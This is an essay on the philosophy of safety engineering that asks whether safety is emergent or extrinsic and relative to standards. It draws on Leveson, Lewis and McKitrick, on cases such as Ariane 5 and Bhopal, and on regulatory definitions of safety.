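# Is safety an emergent property, or one relative to environment and standards?

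## The claim that safety is emergent and the objection to it

Safety engineering tries to stop systems such as aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and software from killing or injuring people or doing other serious damage. Many people in the field hold that safety is an emergent property, meaning a property of a whole system that its parts do not have individually. The word "emergent" comes from philosophy and the science of complex systems, and philosophers have often used it more strictly, for a novelty in the whole that nobody could deduce from knowledge of the parts. A critic can reply that safety does not require such novelty. A machine may be safe in one place and dangerous in another, or acceptable to one regulator and not to another, and neither fact has much to do with novelty arising from its parts. On this view, engineers have noticed something true about safety but are wrong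 to call it emergence.

### What safety engineers mean

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she calls safety "clearly an emergent property of systems" and gives the example of a valve in a plant. An engineer can assess the valve's reliability by studying it alone, but cannot tell from this whether the plant is acceptably safe. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that the valve will behave as its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. She adds that the "safety of the valve" is meaningless unless we know where the valve is used, because safety depends on how the valve relates to the plant's other components.

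An accident at a batch chemical reactor in England shows why Leveson thinks safety is emergent. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the water flow. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents were released into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification. The danger came from having catalyst in the reactor while the water flow was low, so in *Engineering a Safer World* Leveson treats the reactor's safety as depending on a constraint that links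 the states of the catalyst and water valves.

The claim is common well beyond her work. DNV, the Norwegian risk-assurance company, makes almost the same claim in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*: components do not possess safety, because safety arises from their interactions. Stoop (2016), in *Safety*, remarks that people frequently treat safety as emergent, though he puts more weight on hazards that designers build in early and that become apparent only in operation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, instead calls safety emergent because it has a short description at the level of the composed system and a needlessly complicated one at the level of components. Safety could be emergent in this sense even where the interactions are well understood.

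Leveson's wording in the book suggests a strong sense of emergence, but her example suggests a weaker one. She takes the idea from systems theory, the study of systems as wholes that developed around the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It treats a complex system as a hierarchy of levels, where some properties characteristic of a level are "irreducible". In an earlier essay, quoted in the Understanding Society blog post *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, she likewise refers to "emergent or irreducible properties". But her example in the book is the shape of an apple, which she says the apple's cells can eventually explain, although "shape of an apple" has no meaning in the language that describes cells. As the blog post notes, philosophers of science do not usually call a property irreducible if the lower level explains it.

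Her later writing removes most of the doubt. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, attacks the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel for suggesting that emergent outcomes escape causal explanation. She answers that they are caused by interactions. An aircraft's weight is the sum of its components' weights, she writes, but gridlock cannot be calculated by adding up individual cars. It depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel and whether earlier jams have taught some of them to leave at another hour. She can still explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday rush hour. In an appendix she writes that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". She is even willing to call emergent properties "resultant", the word Hollnagel had used for their opposite.

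For Leveson, emergence rules out the long-standing engineering method of analysing components one by one and then combining the results. She argues that this method works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, take part in no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and interact in ways that people can examine two at a time. A property is emergent when some of these assumptions fail for it. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, she likewise says that nobody can identify an emergent property by looking only at individual components. Two people may each behave in a way that seems safe in isolation and still cause harm when they work together.

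### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergent" in at least two senses. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from full knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the most developed early version of this idea to C. D. Broad in 1925. Broad held that some wholes have characteristic properties that would not follow from even the most complete knowledge of their parts "in isolation or in other wholes". Consciousness is the usual candidate today. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) reports David Chalmers's view that it is the only real case.

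Weak emergence is a less strict notion, in which the parts and their interactions completely determine the property, but the property is still distinct from them or hard to derive from them. A standard example is a flock of starlings, which looks coordinated even though the birds' individual movements look random.

Accounts of weak emergence differ over how distinct, or how hard to derive, the property has to be. On a strict account, which Axelsson takes from the philosopher Mark Bedau, a property is weakly emergent only if deriving it takes at least a simulation, meaning a step-by-step run of the system. Properties that merely make no sense at the level of the parts are called only "nominally" emergent, and the apple's shape seems to be one of these. Looser accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require only that interaction among the parts give the whole a property that none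 of the parts has.

Leveson's claim that component-by-component analysis fails comes close to that looser idea. Whether the emergence she describes would pass Bedau's test depends on the system, because some hazards can be found only by simulation, while an engineer can find others by reading a wiring diagram. She is certainly not claiming strong emergence, since she expects to explain the behaviour and usually to predict it. A critic who showed only that safety involves no irreducible novelty of Broad's kind would therefore not have refuted her view.

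The encyclopedia entry excludes artefacts on the ground that what makes something an artefact depends on human language and practice, which raises separate problems. Aircraft and chemical plants are artefacts, so while philosophers' definitions of emergence built for tornadoes and ant colonies may still apply to them, this needs to be argued rather than assumed.

### From interactions to surroundings

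The objection applies when safety is called emergent for a reason other than interaction among the parts. For example, Mühlberg (2022) writes in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* that safety and security are emergent properties that apply only to a system in use in a specific context and environment. His example is a processor that may operate safely at the outdoor temperatures expected in Belgium but not at those in Ethiopia. Similarly, he writes that control software may be secure enough on a factory's isolated network but not on a public one, where an attacker could alter the messages.

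These examples show that safety can depend on the environment, but they don't show that it is emergent. (The processor would have to be in Ethiopia's hot lowlands, since the highlands are mild, so an environment needs a finer description than the name of a country.) The processor has the same parts in the same arrangement in both places, and only the air outside it differs. A manufacturer could probably specify the safe temperature range. The example doesn't depend on how the parts combine, or on whether anyone could work out the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts.

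Philosophers have a separate term, "extrinsic", for properties that depend on something outside the thing that has them. Perfect duplicates can differ in their extrinsic properties, but they share all their intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of anything outside it. Safety is extrinsic because two processors identical to the last atom can differ in safety if one is in Brussels and the other is in a desert.

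Being extrinsic does not make a property emergent. Weight is engineers' stock example of a property that is not emergent, because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. Yet weight depends on surroundings: the same aircraft would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon. Reliability, which Leveson also contrasts with safety, is a probability "under given conditions", so its definition also refers to surroundings. If dependence on the environment were enough for emergence, both weight and reliability would be emergent.

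Mühlberg gives a better reason than the weather elsewhere in the same paper, where he writes that safety involves interactions between hardware, software and the operating environment. Leveson also mixes emergence with dependence on environment. *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the valve's relation to the rest of the plant alongside a landing procedure that is safe in one aircraft or set of circumstances but not in another, and a gun that is harmless in an empty desert. Leveson adds in a footnote that the safety of a component is undefined except in a specific environment. For a valve, the rest of the plant is the environment. The valve example therefore supports both the claim that the valve's safety is extrinsic to the valve and the claim that the plant's safety arises from interactions among its components, but someone could accept the first and doubt the second.

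Perhaps engineers have a wider concept of emergence. Axelsson quotes several descriptions of it from the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering, the field's professional body, and one of them covers properties that depend on a system's structure and "on its interactions with the environment". *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of the ways engineers argue that a system is safe, interprets Leveson similarly, as saying that safety emerges from elements of both the system and its environment. In this wider sense, the processor example is not a mistake. But "emergent" then describes both a reactor whose parts combine dangerously and a chip that someone has taken somewhere hot.

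### A schema with three places

It helps to write out what "safe" leaves unsaid. In full, the claim that a system is safe has three places to fill:

*System S is safe in environment E by standard N if the probability of a loss that N counts, when S operates in E, is no greater than the limit N sets.*

*S*, the system, is whatever lies inside the boundary the speaker has chosen, such as a chip, a plant, or a plant with its staff. *E* is everything outside that boundary that affects the system or is affected by it, such as air temperature, other traffic or bystanders. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned count as unacceptable, such as death, injury or damage. *N*, the standard, is a rule or judgement that fixes which outcomes count as losses and how much risk of them is acceptable. *N* must also specify the unit for that limit, since one death per million flights and one per million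 hours are different demands. Where several kinds of loss matter, *N* may set a limit for each.

In the processor example, *S* and *N* stay fixed and *E* changes. The heat raises the probability of a loss above the limit, and "safe" becomes false. Changing the standard alone can have the same effect. If a regulator halves the limit, a plant that only narrowly met the old one becomes unsafe by the new one, even though the plant has not changed. Mühlberg's definition also allows for this, because it ties safety to an acceptable level of risk and relies on society, standards and regulations to determine what is acceptable.

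Leveson, who defines safety by the losses that a system's stakeholders identify, says that her approach does not emphasise a probabilistic definition of risk, and she regards the accuracy of probability figures for complex systems as controversial. Someone who shares her doubts can retain the three places but replace the probability with a requirement that the system's controls keep it out of the hazards that *N* is concerned with. A hazard is a state or source that can lead to a loss given certain conditions in the environment.

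Components do not appear in the schema, but they affect the probability, because how likely the reactor is to overheat depends on how its valves, computer and alarms act together. The schema therefore does not settle whether safety is emergent. Someone who thinks it is can argue that the emergence lies in how the parts jointly produce that probability, while an opponent can argue that the other two places in the schema explain why safety varies from one setting to the next.

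### The objection, premise by premise

The objection is a reconstruction from several literatures, mainly the philosophy of emergence and software engineers' work on classifying system qualities. No author appears to have published it in full. *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (2016) contains one part of it, a distinction between "systemal" properties, which belong to a single system, and "relational" properties, which cannot be defined without mentioning something outside the system. Its examples of relational properties are usability and security, which cryptographers define against an attacker with stated powers. The paper does not discuss safety.

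In *Classification of quality attributes for predictability in component-based systems*, Crnkovic and Larsson sort the attributes of software systems by what an engineer must know to predict them. To predict how much memory a program occupies, it may be enough to know how much each component uses. Other attributes depend on the software's architecture, on several different attributes of the components, or on how people use the system. Crnkovic and Larsson discuss "emerging" attributes, which are visible in the system but not in any component, among those that depend on several component attributes. They give safety as an example of a different class, attributes that depend on the state of the system's environment.

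Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another while nothing in the system changes. Safety is therefore extrinsic.
2. A system can be safe by one standard and unsafe by another in the same environment.
3. Safety concerns what a system does in operation, and not only what it is made of.
4. An emergent property has to arise from the system's own components and their interactions, and it has to be irreducible to them, or at least distinct from them or hard to derive from them.
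5. A property can depend on environment, standards and activity without arising from components in the way that premise 4 requires.
6. When engineers call safety emergent, the reasons they usually give are the dependences described in premises 1 to 3.
7. No property that is extrinsic or relative to standards is ever emergent.

Premises 1 to 6 support the modest objection, that the usual reasons for calling safety emergent show only that safety is extrinsic and relative to standards. Adding premise 7 gives the strong objection, that safety cannot be emergent. The strong objection does not need premises 3 to 6, because the variation in premises 1 and 2 and the ban in premise 7 are enough.

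Premises 1 and 2 seem hard to deny given the schema. Premise 3 is vaguer, and Hollnagel's Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, is only one way to make it specific. Anyone who prefers the handbook's wider definition, which includes the environment, could challenge premise 4. Weight supports premise 5, because an object's weight varies with its surroundings but is still the sum of the weights of its parts.

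Premise 6, a claim about what engineers say, is only partly right. It fits the passage about Belgium and Ethiopia, but not the reactor or the traffic jam, where the reason given is interaction among the parts. The word "usually" is a guess, since nobody seems to have counted which kind of reason is more common. Even if premise 6 were true of most engineers, the modest objection would only remove a bad argument for emergence. Safety might still be emergent because of interaction among the parts, as in the reactor.

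The strong objection does not depend on anyone's reasons, but it needs premise 7, which is by far the boldest of the seven. The most promising support for that premise comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose theory of emergence leaves out relational properties. The software engineers who come nearest to stating the objection do not support the premise. In *Concerning Predictability in Dependable Component-Based Systems*, Crnkovic, Larsson and Preiss (2005) returned to the classification and asked which of their classes a single property could belong to at once. They excluded some combinations by definition, such as a property that is both emerging and a simple function of the same property in the components. But they gave safety as an example of a property that is at once emerging, dependent on use and dependent on the environment. This contradicts premise 7, although it is a judgement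 by three engineers, informed by a questionnaire to about a dozen researchers, and they do not argue for it at length.

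## How safety depends on the environment

The first premise of the objection is that a system can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another, even if the system itself stays the same. Few engineers would disagree, but some also speak of "inherent" safety, and several philosophers hold that tendencies such as fragility belong to a thing wherever it is. If safety is such a tendency, the premise is false. A fair test of the premise has to apply the same standard in both environments.

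### The duplicates test

By the usual test, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, a property is intrinsic if perfect duplicates could not differ in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the example of mass and weight. A perfect copy of an aircraft would weigh less on the Moon than the original does on Earth, but its mass would be the same.

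The test has to include possible copies as well as actual ones. The encyclopedia's example is the property of being a popular man with a mass of 500 kg. If there are no such men, no two actual copies differ in this property, so a test limited to actual things would wrongly class it as intrinsic. Including possible copies is useful in engineering, because a particular refinery or a new kind of rocket may be the only one of its kind.

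Lewis and Rae Langton also worked on another approach, based on whether a thing could have the property if nothing else existed. A property meets their four conditions if something alone in the universe could have it or lack it, and something with company could also have it or lack it. Being six metres from a rhododendron fails, because nothing could have that property alone. Safety seems to pass, because a spaceship with its crew aboard could be safe or unsafe in an otherwise empty universe, depending on its air supply, and could be either in a crowded universe too.

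But Langton and Lewis knew that meeting the four conditions does not guarantee that a property is intrinsic. The property of being either a cube that is alone or a non-cube that has company meets all four, yet it is extrinsic, since a lone cube would lose it as soon as anything else came into existence. The duplicates test also correctly classifies the spaceship's safety as extrinsic, because two perfect copies of the ship can differ in safety if a meteoroid is heading for only one of them.

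A property can be relational without being extrinsic, although people often use the two words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having longer legs than arms, which depends on how parts of one's body compare but still seems intrinsic. Similarly, the danger in the English reactor that released its contents lay in a relation between the catalyst and the cooling water. Both were inside the reactor, so every perfect copy would have had the same relation. The duplicates test detects only dependence on things outside the system.

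### The same gun in two places

Leveson gives the example of someone who takes a gun into a desert with nobody else for hundreds of miles, points it away from themselves and pulls the trigger. She calls this both reliable and safe. Doing the same thing in a crowded shopping mall would not be safe, though the gun would be just as reliable.

We can turn this into a duplicates test by supposing that there is an identical gun in each place and that the standard in both is that nobody should be shot. A loss requires somebody in the bullet's path, which is likely only in the mall. So the guns differ in safety even though they are internally identical.

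Leveson concludes more broadly that "safety depends on context, while reliability does not". The first half follows from the example, but the second is too strong, because reliability also depends on conditions. A gun full of desert sand, for instance, may well jam. Her argument requires only that the gun could fire equally well in both places while being much more dangerous in one of them.

The environment can change how a system behaves, as well as whether anyone is there to be harmed. The gun example makes the premise look almost trivial because it involves only the second effect, and the gun behaves the same either way. Leveson mentions medical treatments that staff use reliably for years until something changes and makes them unsafe, and procedures that work in normal times but may cause harm in a pandemic. A case from rocketry is much better documented.

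### The inertial units on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. According to Furniss, who reported on the inquiry for the aviation press, the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

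The error occurred in code that had no purpose during flight. Before lift-off, each unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north, and the calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known position. Ariane 4's engineers let this code run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would stay common to both rockets. The alignment code therefore kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

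The software calculated a number called the "horizontal bias", which was related to the horizontal velocity the unit sensed and indicated how precise the alignment was. It stored this number in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent extremely large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can represent only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If the horizontal bias went above that range, the conversion would fail and the processor would register an error.

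The engineers' analysis found seven variables that could cause such an error, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that Ariane 4's trajectory during the first 40 seconds kept the horizontal bias within its limit, with an adequate margin. But Ariane 5 accelerated hard from the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Nearly 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the horizontal bias became too large to convert.

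Even then the rocket might have survived. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind, which makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault and a healthy spare is available. But the spare ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The main computer processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off.

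This is nearly a duplicates test, but the units on the two rockets were only "practically the same" and entered flight mode at different points in the countdown. Simulations partly make up for these differences, since investigators reproduced the failure by feeding the real Ariane 5 trajectory into a computer running the unit's software. Nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that a perfect copy of the unit would have failed this way on Ariane 4's trajectory.

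However, the change was in the rest of the rocket, which is part of the environment of an inertial unit but not of the rocket, since the unit is one of the rocket's components. The board found that neither the weather nor any other external factor contributed to the failure. The accident therefore shows that an inertial unit's safety is extrinsic to the unit, but it isn't evidence that a rocket's safety is extrinsic to the rocket. The wreckage is better evidence for that. It fell over about 12 square kilometres of mostly mangrove swamp and savanna, and an identical rocket breaking up over a city would have endangered far more people.

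The software's design errors did not make it unsafe on Ariane 4, though one could object that it was unsafe all along and that Ariane 5 only exposed this. The inquiry does blame design errors, and every copy of the unit would have shut down if its horizontal bias had exceeded the limit. But the bias could not exceed the limit on Ariane 4, so the 57 successful flights were not lucky escapes. The mistake was to take those flights as evidence about a different rocket. Leveson warns that continued success is evidence only about conditions we have already encountered. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a commentary on the accident, cites the engineer Henry Petroski for a similar pattern in the history of bridges, where failures often came from extending a design and not from its first, cautious use.

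The remedies addressed both the unit and its fit with the rocket. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists two changes to the unit: the alignment code would stop at lift-off, and an error would no longer shut down the processor. Engineers would also test the electronics with simulations of real trajectories to check whether the unit suited the rocket. The project partners had previously agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The inquiry board thought every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating restrictions, which would amount to a description of the environments in which it is safe.

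### Vulnerability and extrinsic dispositions

A philosopher could accept all of this and still say that safety is intrinsic. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Danger looks like a disposition too, a tendency to cause losses, and a safe system has little of it. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, lists Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar among the philosophers who think that all dispositions are intrinsic. On their view, the gun in the desert might be just as dangerous as the one in the mall but have no opportunity to cause losses.

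Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. She identifies a disposition by four marks. It has a characteristic manifestation, such as breaking, and there are circumstances that would typically trigger that manifestation, such as a blow. A statement about what would happen in those circumstances is typically true of things that have the disposition, and we can refer to the disposition with an expression such as "disposed to break when struck". Fragility has all four marks, but so do some properties that a thing can lose without changing internally. Her first case, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although its shape hasn't changed.

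Vulnerability, another of her cases, is the closest to safety. Something is vulnerable if an attack would be likely to harm it. If the inhabitants of a city that bombers could destroy build a defence system outside it that shoots down every hostile aircraft, the city is no longer vulnerable to air attack, even though its buildings haven't changed. Safety engineers are more often concerned with harm a system does to others than with harm it suffers, but a barrier can prevent either. A blast wall around a fireworks store protects the neighbours much as the defence system protects the city.

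McKitrick considers three main objections. The first is that a description may mention outside things even though the property it describes is intrinsic. "Shaped like the Eiffel Tower" mentions a tower in Paris, but a souvenir would keep its shape if the tower fell down. The key is different, because changing the lock takes away its ability to open the door, not just a way of describing that ability. The second objection is that an intrinsic disposition always underlies the supposedly extrinsic one. For example, the key can open this door because it can open locks of a certain shape. That may be true, but then the key has two dispositions, and having one is no reason to deny the other. The third objection is that only "natural" properties, those that mark genuine similarities between things, can be real dispositions. But a wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile and have little else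 in common, so a rule strict enough to exclude vulnerability might exclude fragility too.

Park replies that the key and the city never lose their dispositions. McKitrick agrees that a disposition can exist without showing itself. The key would open the door if someone put the old lock back, so for Park it still has the disposition to open it. Similarly, he holds that the city is vulnerable now because it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defence system. He traces both dispositions to the object's atomic structure, which does not depend on anything outside it. He adds that McKitrick's extrinsic dispositions are causally inert and explain nothing, so we should not believe in them without need. He also appeals to the intuition that a piece of glass alone in the universe would still be fragile.

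Park's argument about the key proves too much. If we may imagine a different lock, then any key has the disposition to open any door, because we can always imagine a lock that fits. The same reasoning would make every machine unsafe, since there is always some environment in which it would kill someone. Park's statement about the city has a related problem, because a city that would be vulnerable without its defences may not be vulnerable with them. Park's own example of an extrinsic property is being a brother. An only child would be a brother if his parents had another baby, but he isn't one now.

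The objection about explanation is stronger. The key's shape explains how it moves the bolt, and its extrinsic properties seem to add nothing. But to explain why a city survived an air raid undamaged, or predict whether one will, we need to know about its defence system. McKitrick can agree that fragility is intrinsic, and so that a glass alone in the universe would still be fragile, because she claims only that some dispositions are extrinsic. It is much less obvious that a gun alone in the universe would be dangerous.

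A better version of Park's position includes the environment in the property itself. Mühlberg's processor keeps the property of being safe *if operated in Belgium* even when someone ships it to a hot desert, because it would still work properly back in Brussels. Every perfect copy has this property too, provided that the laws of nature stay the same. The property is therefore intrinsic, or very nearly so, and a manufacturer can print it on a data sheet. Copies can differ only in whether they are safe in their current environment.

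Premise 1 is true of a system's safety in its actual environment, which is usually what people want to know about when they ask whether something is safe. But an engineer who certifies a design for stated operating conditions is talking about its safety under those conditions. That property isn't extrinsic, which is a problem for defenders of the strong objection. They could deny that it is emergent only by appealing to the standard.

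### Inherent hazards and inherently safer design

Cyanide is toxic even in a locked cupboard, but this is consistent with the first premise. Park treats cyanide's disposition to kill people as intrinsic, and he is surely right, but the disposition is defined by reference to an environment, a human body that takes in the cyanide. Toxicity varies between species (chocolate can poison a dog in amounts that would not harm a person), but once we specify the species and the dose, all samples of the same chemical are equally toxic. Toxicity can therefore be listed on a data sheet, while the safety of a particular jar of cyanide in a particular house still depends on who can open the cupboard.

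Even when a hazard is entirely internal to a system, the probability of a loss can depend on the system's environment.

Chemical engineers go further and describe some designs as inherently safer. The idea owes most to Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz argued in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", that companies should eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. Another AIChE article traces his thinking to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. It also gives a much older example of the principle, Alfred Nobel's invention of dynamite, which made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert material.

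The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is a natural case for Kletz's approach. *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects* (Hoff, 2023) summarises the accident. The pesticide plant in India stored an intermediate chemical, methyl isocyanate, in three underground tanks that each held 18,000 US gallons. Water got into a tank and set off a violent reaction, and several safety devices failed to contain the gas. The gas reached more than 500,000 people, and estimates of the deaths range from 4,000 to 20,000. A plant that consumed the chemical as fast as it made it would have had far less to release. Such a plant would also be safer almost anywhere it was built, which makes its extra safety seem intrinsic.

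An internal change can improve a property everywhere even if the property also depends on the surroundings. Taking the seats out of an aircraft reduces its weight on both the Earth and the Moon, but weight is still extrinsic because it depends on gravity. Similarly, an empty tank is an intrinsic cause of safety, and often a very important one, but this doesn't show that safety itself is intrinsic, because safety also depends on the surroundings.

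Kletz also took surroundings into account. Hoff quotes another of his sayings beside the famous one: "People who aren't there can't be killed." This is advice about where to put people, and moving them away from a storage tank protects them without changing anything inside it. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) likewise describes his method as reducing hazards, exposure to them, or both. AIChE's examples of inherently safer design include building a village near a river on high ground instead of relying on dikes. The high ground makes the village safer even if the houses are identical. "Inherent" here means that safety does not rely on an added protective device, so a good location can make a design inherently safer.

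Sometimes we can't say which of two designs is inherently safer without specifying their surroundings. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* compares carbon steel with a stainless alloy. The alloy corrodes more slowly in some processes, but chlorides can crack it, and the cracks are hard to detect before the part fails catastrophically. Where chlorides are present, carbon steel with a strong inspection programme may therefore be inherently safer. If the chlorides come from elsewhere in the plant, this shows only that the steel part's safety is extrinsic to it, as with the inertial unit on Ariane 5.

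### Safety built in at the design stage

Stoop claims that safety as a whole is "primarily an inherent property", which designers define and build in from the conceptual phase onwards. His best example is the stall. When the angle between an aircraft's wings and the oncoming air becomes too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and they lose lift. A stall killed the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896. Wilbur Wright first experienced one in 1901, after which the Wright brothers chose a layout that made recovery gentle. Better design and training have since made stalls much less of a problem, but they still sometimes cause airliners to crash. Stoop wants designers to deal with the hazard at its source, and he suggests a device that would produce a new aerodynamic force in an emergency to bring the nose down.

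Every perfect copy of an airliner would stall at the same angle in the same air, so the tendency to stall is about as intrinsic as a hazard can be. But how likely it is to kill anyone depends on other factors, such as the weather and the crew. Before Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, ice had blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the pilots reacted badly to the loss of reliable readings. An identical aircraft that did not meet the ice would probably have completed the flight safely. Stoop has shown that an important cause of accidents is built into the aircraft and that it makes sense to address it there, but not that the aircraft is equally safe in all weather and with all crews.

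Stoop gives a similar example from the railways. The Dutch and Belgian operators ordered special trains from the Italian manufacturer AnsaldoBreda for a new high-speed line between Amsterdam and Brussels. The trains passed all the European certification procedures. During a few days of snow at the start of 2013, a metal plate fell off a train and a battery pack caught fire. The Belgian authorities withdrew permission to operate the trains, the Dutch followed, and the trains went back to Italy after 40 days in service. Stoop blames the way the project was set up. Each of the sixteen parties optimised its own part according to its own contract, and no one was in charge of the whole.

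Stoop may well be right that the trouble began years before the snow. But a fault that designers introduce early can still cause a failure only in particular weather, just as the unprotected variable from Ariane 4 caused one only on a different rocket. Stoop's verdict on the project complicates the example, since he says the system proved safe but neither available nor reliable. Perhaps he means that the authorities stopped the trains before anything worse happened.

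Later in the same paper he calls safety a function of "context, culture, content, structure and time", so he does not claim that it is independent of its surroundings. By "inherent" he seems to mean that the causes of safety and danger go back to early design decisions, which is a claim about when they arise. The duplicates test does not concern timing, and a property can originate in early design and still be extrinsic. For example, designers largely settle an aircraft's mass before anyone builds it, but its weight also depends on gravity.

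### A system that is safe everywhere

A large foam block from a children's play area might come close to being safe in every realistic environment. It seems odd to say that its safety depends on the environment, since moving it almost anywhere would not make it dangerous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thing can have an extrinsic property "in an intrinsic fashion". For example, the property of being either made of tin or married is extrinsic, because some people have it only through their relation to a spouse. But a piece of tin has it just by being tin, and so does every perfect copy of that piece. Similarly, the foam block might be safe because of what it is, while the gun in the desert is safe because of where it is. If safety were an intrinsic property, everything safe would be safe in the way the block is. The gun alone is enough to show that safety isn't intrinsic,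 and premise 1 is only that a system *can* be safe in one place and unsafe in another.

The block is not a perfect example either. Many foams give off poisonous smoke when they burn, including hydrogen cyanide, and a fire in a play area could realistically happen. Strictly, every possible copy of the block would have to be safe in every possible environment, and probably nothing is that safe. The word "realistic" avoids this problem by limiting the claim to a list of environments somebody has drawn up. Such a list can go out of date. An engineer working on Ariane 4 could reasonably have left out a trajectory on which horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the omission did no harm until the unit went into another rocket. A longer list gives more protection against such surprises, but it is harder to satisfy, especially for a machine such as an aircraft or a reactor that needs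 large amounts of energy to do its job.

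## How safety depends on standards of acceptable loss

The same bridge, in the same surroundings, can be safe by one standard and unsafe by another. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that people come to harm on bridges that never collapse. They climb on the arches, dive off, throw things at the boats below and sometimes jump to their deaths. Bridge designers have not traditionally been held responsible for most of this. A sturdy bridge with low railings is safe if the standard covers only collapse, but may be unsafe if it also covers suicide.

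The Swedish philosopher Hansson thinks we have to answer "safe against what?" before we can say how far a designer's responsibility extends. A standard answers this question and also limits the risk of each loss. Most official definitions of safety include such a standard, which supports the second premise of the objection.

### Five definitions of safety

William Lowrance, an American writer on science policy, proposed in 1976 that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite him for a similar definition, dominant in industry, of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Lowrance's own definition oddly implies that asbestos was safe for as long as people judged its risks acceptable. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, avoided this by asking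 what reasonable people would accept if they fully knew the risks.

Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, whereas Lowrance defines it in terms of acceptable risks. Leveson acknowledges that some fields and countries instead work with an acceptable risk of a specific loss.

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It also advises writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can and name the aim instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip-resistant floor covering" instead of "safe floor covering".

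The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers consumer products, defines a safe product as one that poses either no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. The regulation defines every other product as "dangerous".

Under the US rule on medical devices in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks.

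Most of these definitions contain some words about conditions of use and others about acceptability:

| Source | Conditions of use | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowrance | none | risks that people judge acceptable |
| Leveson | none | "unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders" |
| ISO/IEC | "in a given context" | "not tolerable"; "the current values of society" |
| European Union | "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" | "considered acceptable"; "a high level of protection" |
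| Code of Federal Regulations | "intended uses and conditions of use" | benefits "outweigh any probable risks" |

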